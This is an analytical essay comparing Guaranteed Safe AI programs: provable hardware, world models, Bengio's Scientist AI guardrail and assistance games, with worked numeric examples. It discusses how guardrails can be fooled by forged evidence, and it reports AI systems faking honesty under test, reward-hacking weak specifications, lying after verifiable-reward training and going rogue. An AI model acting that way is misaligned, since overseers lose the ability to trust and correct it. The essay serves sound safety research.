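- Asking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she agrees if she wants the space and refuses if she needs the samples.

The robot therefore asks, even though discarding the box looks like a good idea on average. The reason is general. Let U be the value to the person of some action, with inaction worth 0. If she always answers correctly, asking yields whichever is larger, U or 0. In every case this is at least U and at least 0, so

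E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the machine's uncertainty. Asking is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks that U could be either positive or negative. If the robot were certain of her answer, it would gain nothing by asking.

People also make mistakes. If the researcher gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 9(1 − e) − 4e = 9 − 13e, which is more than 5 as long as e is below about 31%. A more confident robot tolerates much less error:

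| Robot's confidence that she wants the space | Value of discarding | Value of asking, no mistakes | Value of asking, 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 8.35 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.385 |

When the robot is 99% confident and the error rate is 5%, it discards the box without asking, which is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if the true probability is still 90%, the researcher loses more than 3 points on average each time, and because the robot doesn't ask, it misses the answers that would have corrected it.

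Russell calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI. In the example, asking has a positive expected value even with a 5% error rate, so the robot is beneficial on average. But it will still destroy samples she needs in 0.5% of such cases (0.1 × 0.05). Guaranteeing benefit on average doesn't guarantee that harm is rare, and a user might want both guarantees.

The proof also assumes that the machine is really maximizing the person's reward and that its probabilities are accurate. The person must know what she wants, and the machine must correctly estimate how often she errs. Asking must lose fewer points than it gains, and the gain is 4 points for the less confident robot if she makes no mistakes. A refusal must also take effect. Training a neural network to be helpful doesn't guarantee any of this, so a developer would have to establish it separately.

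Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model must include assumptions about how people's behavior relates to their preferences, and that many of the difficulties of reward learning apply here too. If the researcher refuses, it may be because she needs the samples or because she doesn't trust the robot near the freezer. The robot would learn something different from each explanation, but it can't tell from her refusal alone which one is correct.

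The DNA machine raises a more fundamental difficulty. The basic game has one person, whose preferences define what is good. If that person is a customer who wants to cause an epidemic, a machine that learns those preferences perfectly and asks before every step would help the customer cause one. To prevent this, the machine would have to give weight to everyone the order might affect, most of whom it can never ask. Somebody would then have to decide how to represent those people and weigh their interests against the customer's, which is much the same task that Omohundro gives to his safety board.

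## Whether the programs can be combined

A company that makes DNA to order could try to use all four programs at once. Verified software would check each order, tamper-resistant hardware would stop anyone from bypassing the check, a conservative biological model would rule out one kind of harm, and a Bayesian estimate would cover some of the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such mixtures, since a single system in their framework can use a very strict model for its sensors and a weaker one for the people around it. The strength of the overall guarantee depends on which guarantees each part can pass on to the next.

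### Bayesian theories for a formal verifier

In the chemical plant with three theories about its reactor, A and B together hold 99% of the posterior weight and C holds 1%. Suppose the plant's AI now proposes a slower heating schedule. A formal verifier proves that the schedule causes harm with probability at most 10⁻⁴ if A is true, and the same if B is true. It can prove nothing about C, so the plant has to assume that harm is certain in that case. The total probability of harm is then at most

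0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101.

About 99% of this limit comes from C, so a proof a hundred times tighter would lower it only to 0.0100. An experiment that cut C's weight to 0.1% would lower it to 0.0011.

Ammann suggests a way to combine the programs in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. AI systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses and then weigh them by approximate Bayesian inference, as in Bengio's proposal. This would give the verifier weighted hypotheses to work with and Bengio's guardrail proofs about long sequences of actions.

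The limit of 0.0101 holds only if the weights are right. Suppose the neural network that generates the theories never generated a fourth one, D, which should have had a weight of 5%. The correct combined weight of A and B would then be about 94%, and the limit would be almost 0.06.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that a proof's assumptions should be explicit scientific models, and that neural networks may help with the reasoning if the proof shows that their errors are small. For example, if a network proposes 1.414 as the square root of 2, anyone can square it and see that the result, 1.999396, is close to 2.

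Posterior weights only partly pass this test. A checker can calculate the scores of A and B and confirm that A's weight is ten times B's. It cannot confirm in this way that A and B hold 99% of the total, because the total includes theories that the network may never have generated. The hardware camp also wants a way to verify this. Tegmark and Omohundro listed it as an open problem in 2023, asking for proofs that a system had carried out its learning and inference correctly on specified data.

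The plant could avoid relying on the 99% by using Bengio's cautious rule and requiring a proof for every theory above a cutoff. If the three theories started with equal weights, a cutoff just below 0.0033 keeps the true theory in the set with probability at least 99%. Any schedule that passes then causes harm with probability at most 0.01 + 0.0001, or 0.0101 again. But C is above the cutoff, so the slower schedule fails until somebody proves it safe under C as well. This version suits the 2024 framework, where a verifier must already cover a set of possibilities. ARIA wants its modeling language to express both kinds of uncertainty, so that a model can include probabilities for some things and only ranges for others.

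LawZero's current design gives probabilities for statements, as Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero*, and does not supply theories. An operator could still use it to estimate how likely a proof's assumptions are to hold. Suppose the verifier proves that the stormwater tank never overflows if the inflow stays at or below 8 cubic meters an hour, and the predictor estimates a 0.5% chance that the inflow will exceed that rate next year. The estimated chance of an overflow next year is then at most 0.5%. This combination would be easier to build, but the predictor's estimate has no proven error limit, so the result is no longer a sound bound.

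### Certificates that a chip enforces

A certificate is useful to a regulator only if it applies to the controller that is running. Ammann proposes to establish this with cryptographic authentication, possibly on FlexHEG hardware. The certificate for the tank's controller would name the program, the world model, the specification and an expiry date. The chip would run the program only if the proof is valid, the program's cryptographic fingerprint matches the one in the certificate, and the expiry date has not passed. This would stop an operator from replacing the verified controller with a cheaper one or using an outdated proof.

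However, this procedure does not measure the pipe. If the city has installed a wider one, the chip will keep running a controller whose proof assumes an inflow of at most 8. The chip also cannot correct the specification, which it enforces exactly as written. If the specification requires only that the tank never overflow, a controller can meet it by draining the tank so fast that it floods the street below.

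The two programs also differ on what a machine should do when something goes wrong. The hardware camp wants a device to erase its keys or disable itself when it detects tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe and that such systems need a backup. A chip that disabled itself because someone had heated its casing could leave the tank without a controller during a storm. Engineers could put a backup controller on a second chip, but an attacker might trip the sensors on both. The hardware designer and the people modeling the tank would therefore have to agree on a safe response to tampering before either could finish a proof.

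### Verified software underneath

Every research program depends on ordinary software. The hardware camp needs a proof checker and the code that runs it, the world-model camp needs runtime monitors and switching logic, and LawZero's guardrail uses separate code to compare the odds of harm. The bounded-target camp already produces proofs about this kind of software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the help to be mutual, since GS AI methods could produce reliable software and tamper-resistant hardware for other systems' backups.

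This combination is the easiest to build, and it gives the weakest guarantee. Suppose a team verifies the code of the plant's guardrail. The proof shows that the code correctly compares an estimated probability of harm of 0.0117 with the threshold of 0.025. If C is true and the real probability of harm is 0.9, the verified code will still approve the action.

Verified software also depends on the hardware camp's work. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, citing research on Rowhammer. The software proof assumes that the processor works correctly, while the processor's protection depends on correct software. The two can support each other without circularity if both rest on a few parts simple enough for people to inspect directly, such as a short checker and a simple chip to run it. ARIA's list of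 possible applications covers much of this software and hardware, including cryptographic libraries, processors and the firmware that connects them.

### How strong an opponent

A combined guarantee holds only against opponents that every part can withstand. Ammann intends GS AI for systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Tegmark and Omohundro claim protection against an AI of any intelligence. A grid controller that used both programs would be subject to Ammann's limit, even if the stronger claim were true of its chip.

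These positions are closer than they sound. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim assumes a correct physical model of the device, and an AI that discovered new physics could show that the model is wrong. They also ask for formal models of "the capabilities of an adversary", which would be unnecessary if the proof covered every conceivable adversary. Ammann's limit on the AI expresses roughly the same condition as their premise about physics. Her version is more useful to a buyer, who could easily take "any intelligence" to mean that the guarantee has no conditions.

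Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that engineers could build containers able to hold even a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years, although new physics might eventually become a concern. He argued that physicists have explored energies and distances far beyond anything that affects critical infrastructure. That is a good reason not to expect surprises from fundamental physics, but a container could fail much sooner without them, since Rowhammer needed only ordinary electromagnetism.

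The Bayesian camp is concerned with a different danger. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his guarantee covers what an AI does of its own accord, not what bad people use it for.

Tegmark and Omohundro's paper raises a more serious problem for this camp, although they did not direct it at Bengio. They write that evidence is easy to manufacture in an adversarial setting, and that only mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy. A posterior depends on evidence by definition. Suppose an attacker adds one forged measurement that is ten times as likely under A and B as under C. C's weight falls from 1% to about 0.1%, below the 0.33% cutoff, so the cautious rule allows the slower heating schedule.

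The hardware camp could help with this, because tamper-evident sensors that sign their readings would stop an attacker from inventing data. The signature would show that a reading came from the reactor's thermometer, but an attacker could still make the reading misleading by holding an ice pack against the thermometer.

### Who has to adopt it

The programs also differ in how many people must use them before they work. The table compares their requirements, and its last column is an inference from the designs.

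| Program | Who has to adopt it | What a single adopter gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (Omohundro's end state) | Everyone who runs AI | Machines that are harder to take over, but no control over AI on other machines |
| World-model (ARIA's 2024 plan) | Developers of the most powerful AI | Safer use of its own AI |
| Bayesian (as a guardrail) | Anyone who runs an untrusted agent | A check on its own agents |
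| Bounded-target | Anyone who runs the software | Most of the benefit |

Dalrymple said in 2026 that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed international coordination, in which researchers would develop a safe way to use AI and governments would ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous followed it or an equivalent. He still considers this technically possible but no longer politically realistic. His main reason is a Reuters report from late 2025 about a large Chinese effort to end the country's reliance on foreign chipmaking machines. He argues that even if the effort fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they would not agree to slow down. But he thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict their most capable models to vetted organizations.

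Safe use would also rule out much valuable work. Ammann's remedy for hidden messages requires tasks with a single correct answer. Dalrymple would meet this requirement by ranking as many as 50 criteria, each breaking the ties left by the ones before, until only one design remained. He estimates that tasks for which people could write such a specification generate 5–12% of GDP. That is a lot of work, but a country that used its most capable AI only for these tasks would give up far more, and it would have to trust its rivals to accept the same limit.

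Bengio still hopes for an agreement. He proposes a coalition of countries, initially democracies, that would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. His plan needs the coalition even if his technical work succeeds, because a small group could use a perfectly safe AI to build a dictatorship. He now thinks this is probably more likely than losing control of AI. A commenter on the interview thought Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI, because without a ban many people would ask it how to build one.

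These political assumptions matter more to a combined system than to its parts. Without an agreement, a verified firewall still protects the company that installs it, and a tamper-resistant chip its owner's data. But a promise that no dangerous AI will run anywhere fails as soon as one capable developer stays outside the system.

### Which AI systems may help

All four programs expect AI to do much of the work, but their proponents disagree about how much people must trust it. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI provers only on mathematics and computer science and letting them interact only with a theorem-proving program. These provers would learn little about the outside world and have no way to affect it. Ammann wanted narrow systems to help experts write world models, and warned that full automation would leave people exposed to the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception.

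ARIA now relies on general-purpose models, which contain a great deal of knowledge about the outside world. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA assumes that people can benefit from these models without trusting them blindly, but it is still monitoring whether alignment methods keep working and whether the models will stay steerable through 2030.

Tegmark is willing to use the most powerful networks, as long as people deploy only the verified programs those networks produce. In the 2023 paper, AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a network may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code. In that case, the method would start working only after people had built the kind of AI it is meant to control. As an alternative, they suggest giving a second AI full access to the network's inner workings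 and having it extract the knowledge.

Bengio's most urgent request is that AI companies not "use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation of AI systems". Taken literally, this rules out Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to deploy advanced AI only as proof-carrying code, which another AI may have written. But Bengio worries that an AI may recognize a test and pretend to be honest, which would not help it get an invalid proof past a checker. He also says that companies should set a very high standard before they allow such work, and a proof might meet it.

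Whether Bengio's request conflicts with Tegmark's plan depends on what the AI is building. People can write down what a firewall must do, but for a new general-purpose AI they would need a formula for something like honesty, which nobody has. So the request is compatible with the verified software that exists today but conflicts with the most ambitious version of the plan.

Proponents also disagree about training, and Dalrymple has partly changed his own position on it. In November 2025 he told ARIA's interviewer that frontier developers could use the program's tools to train their next models. It is much harder for a model to cheat when it must prove its code correct in all cases than when it only has to pass some tests. By mid-2026 he was urging developers to stop using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the general method behind this kind of training. He argues that rewarding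 a model only for passing a check also rewards it for passing by deception, and that the habit then spreads to the rest of its behavior. He blames such training for what he considers the pathological lying of OpenAI's model o3.

A proof checker blocks many forms of cheating, but Tan's models learned to exploit weak specifications even though Dafny checked every program. If Dalrymple is right, the training that makes a model good at finding proofs could make it a worse choice for drafting specifications, where people do have to trust it to some extent. Using different models for the two tasks would reduce the risk.

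Dalrymple's designs keep the AI that proposes an action separate from whatever checks it. Bengio is moving toward less separation. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the same Scientist AI model could serve as both the agent and its guardrail, answering different questions in each role, so the agent would have no separate guardrail to get around. But both roles would then share the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly gives theory C almost no weight, it may propose heating the reactor and then approve its own proposal.

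Dalrymple has become much more willing to trust AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He now expects many AI systems to be well aligned and some to go rogue, and he wants the well-aligned ones to use ARIA's tools to prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition. The article itself argues that some of the biggest alignment problems are far from solved. The same proof checker would be useful whichever view is right, so building the tools is safer than relying on any one forecast about AI's character.

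### Incompatibility, competition and borrowed credit

In their 2025 and 2026 statements, these proponents rarely criticize one another's programs. Ammann recommends Bengio's inference method and FlexHEG hardware. Dalrymple says GS AI has "a bunch of agendas within it", including ARIA's program. Bengio criticizes AI companies instead, and says the stakes are high enough to justify trying several approaches.

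The programs' requirements are mostly logically compatible. The DNA company could require both a proof, as Omohundro's gatekeeper does, and a low estimate of harm, as Bengio's guardrail does. The combined check would be safer but would refuse more orders. If each check refused 30% of useful orders on its own, together they would refuse between 30% and 60%.

The claim that proof is the *only* path to controllable AI does contradict the others. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who proposes an alternative must explain in detail how it guarantees success. LawZero has published a detailed argument, but it depends on two quantities that nobody can compute, so it falls short of this standard. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless signed the 2024 paper, which counts Bengio's approach as part of the portfolio.

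The programs compete for money, and this is a more immediate problem than whether they are logically compatible. 80,000 Hours reports that a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars, while ARIA's entire program has £59 million. A government that paid for a Scientist AI might have little left for secure chips. ARIA made a similar but smaller choice when it moved £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools.

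Time is also short, and a system that needs several programs can't be finished until the slowest one is done. In 2022 Dalrymple expected his plan to take five to ten years, and he recalls that some people thought this wildly optimistic. By 2026 he thought it would already have needed to be ready to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence.

The two meanings of "portfolio" lead to different expectations. Suppose each of the four programs has a 50% chance of succeeding in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is what matters if they are alternatives, is about 94%. The chance that all four succeed, as a system combining them would require, is about 6%. The programs are not actually independent, since better automated provers would help at least three of them, but the gap would remain large. A funder can reasonably support all four based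 on the first figure, but should not then expect the combined guarantee.

Because the programs share a name, one can also get credit for another's results. To argue that GS AI is feasible, Ammann cites DARPA's work on secure software and the rapid progress of automated provers, whose success rate on one benchmark of competition mathematics rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Better provers help any program that needs proofs, but they will not settle whether the plant's theories include the true one or whether a model of the grid leaves nothing out.
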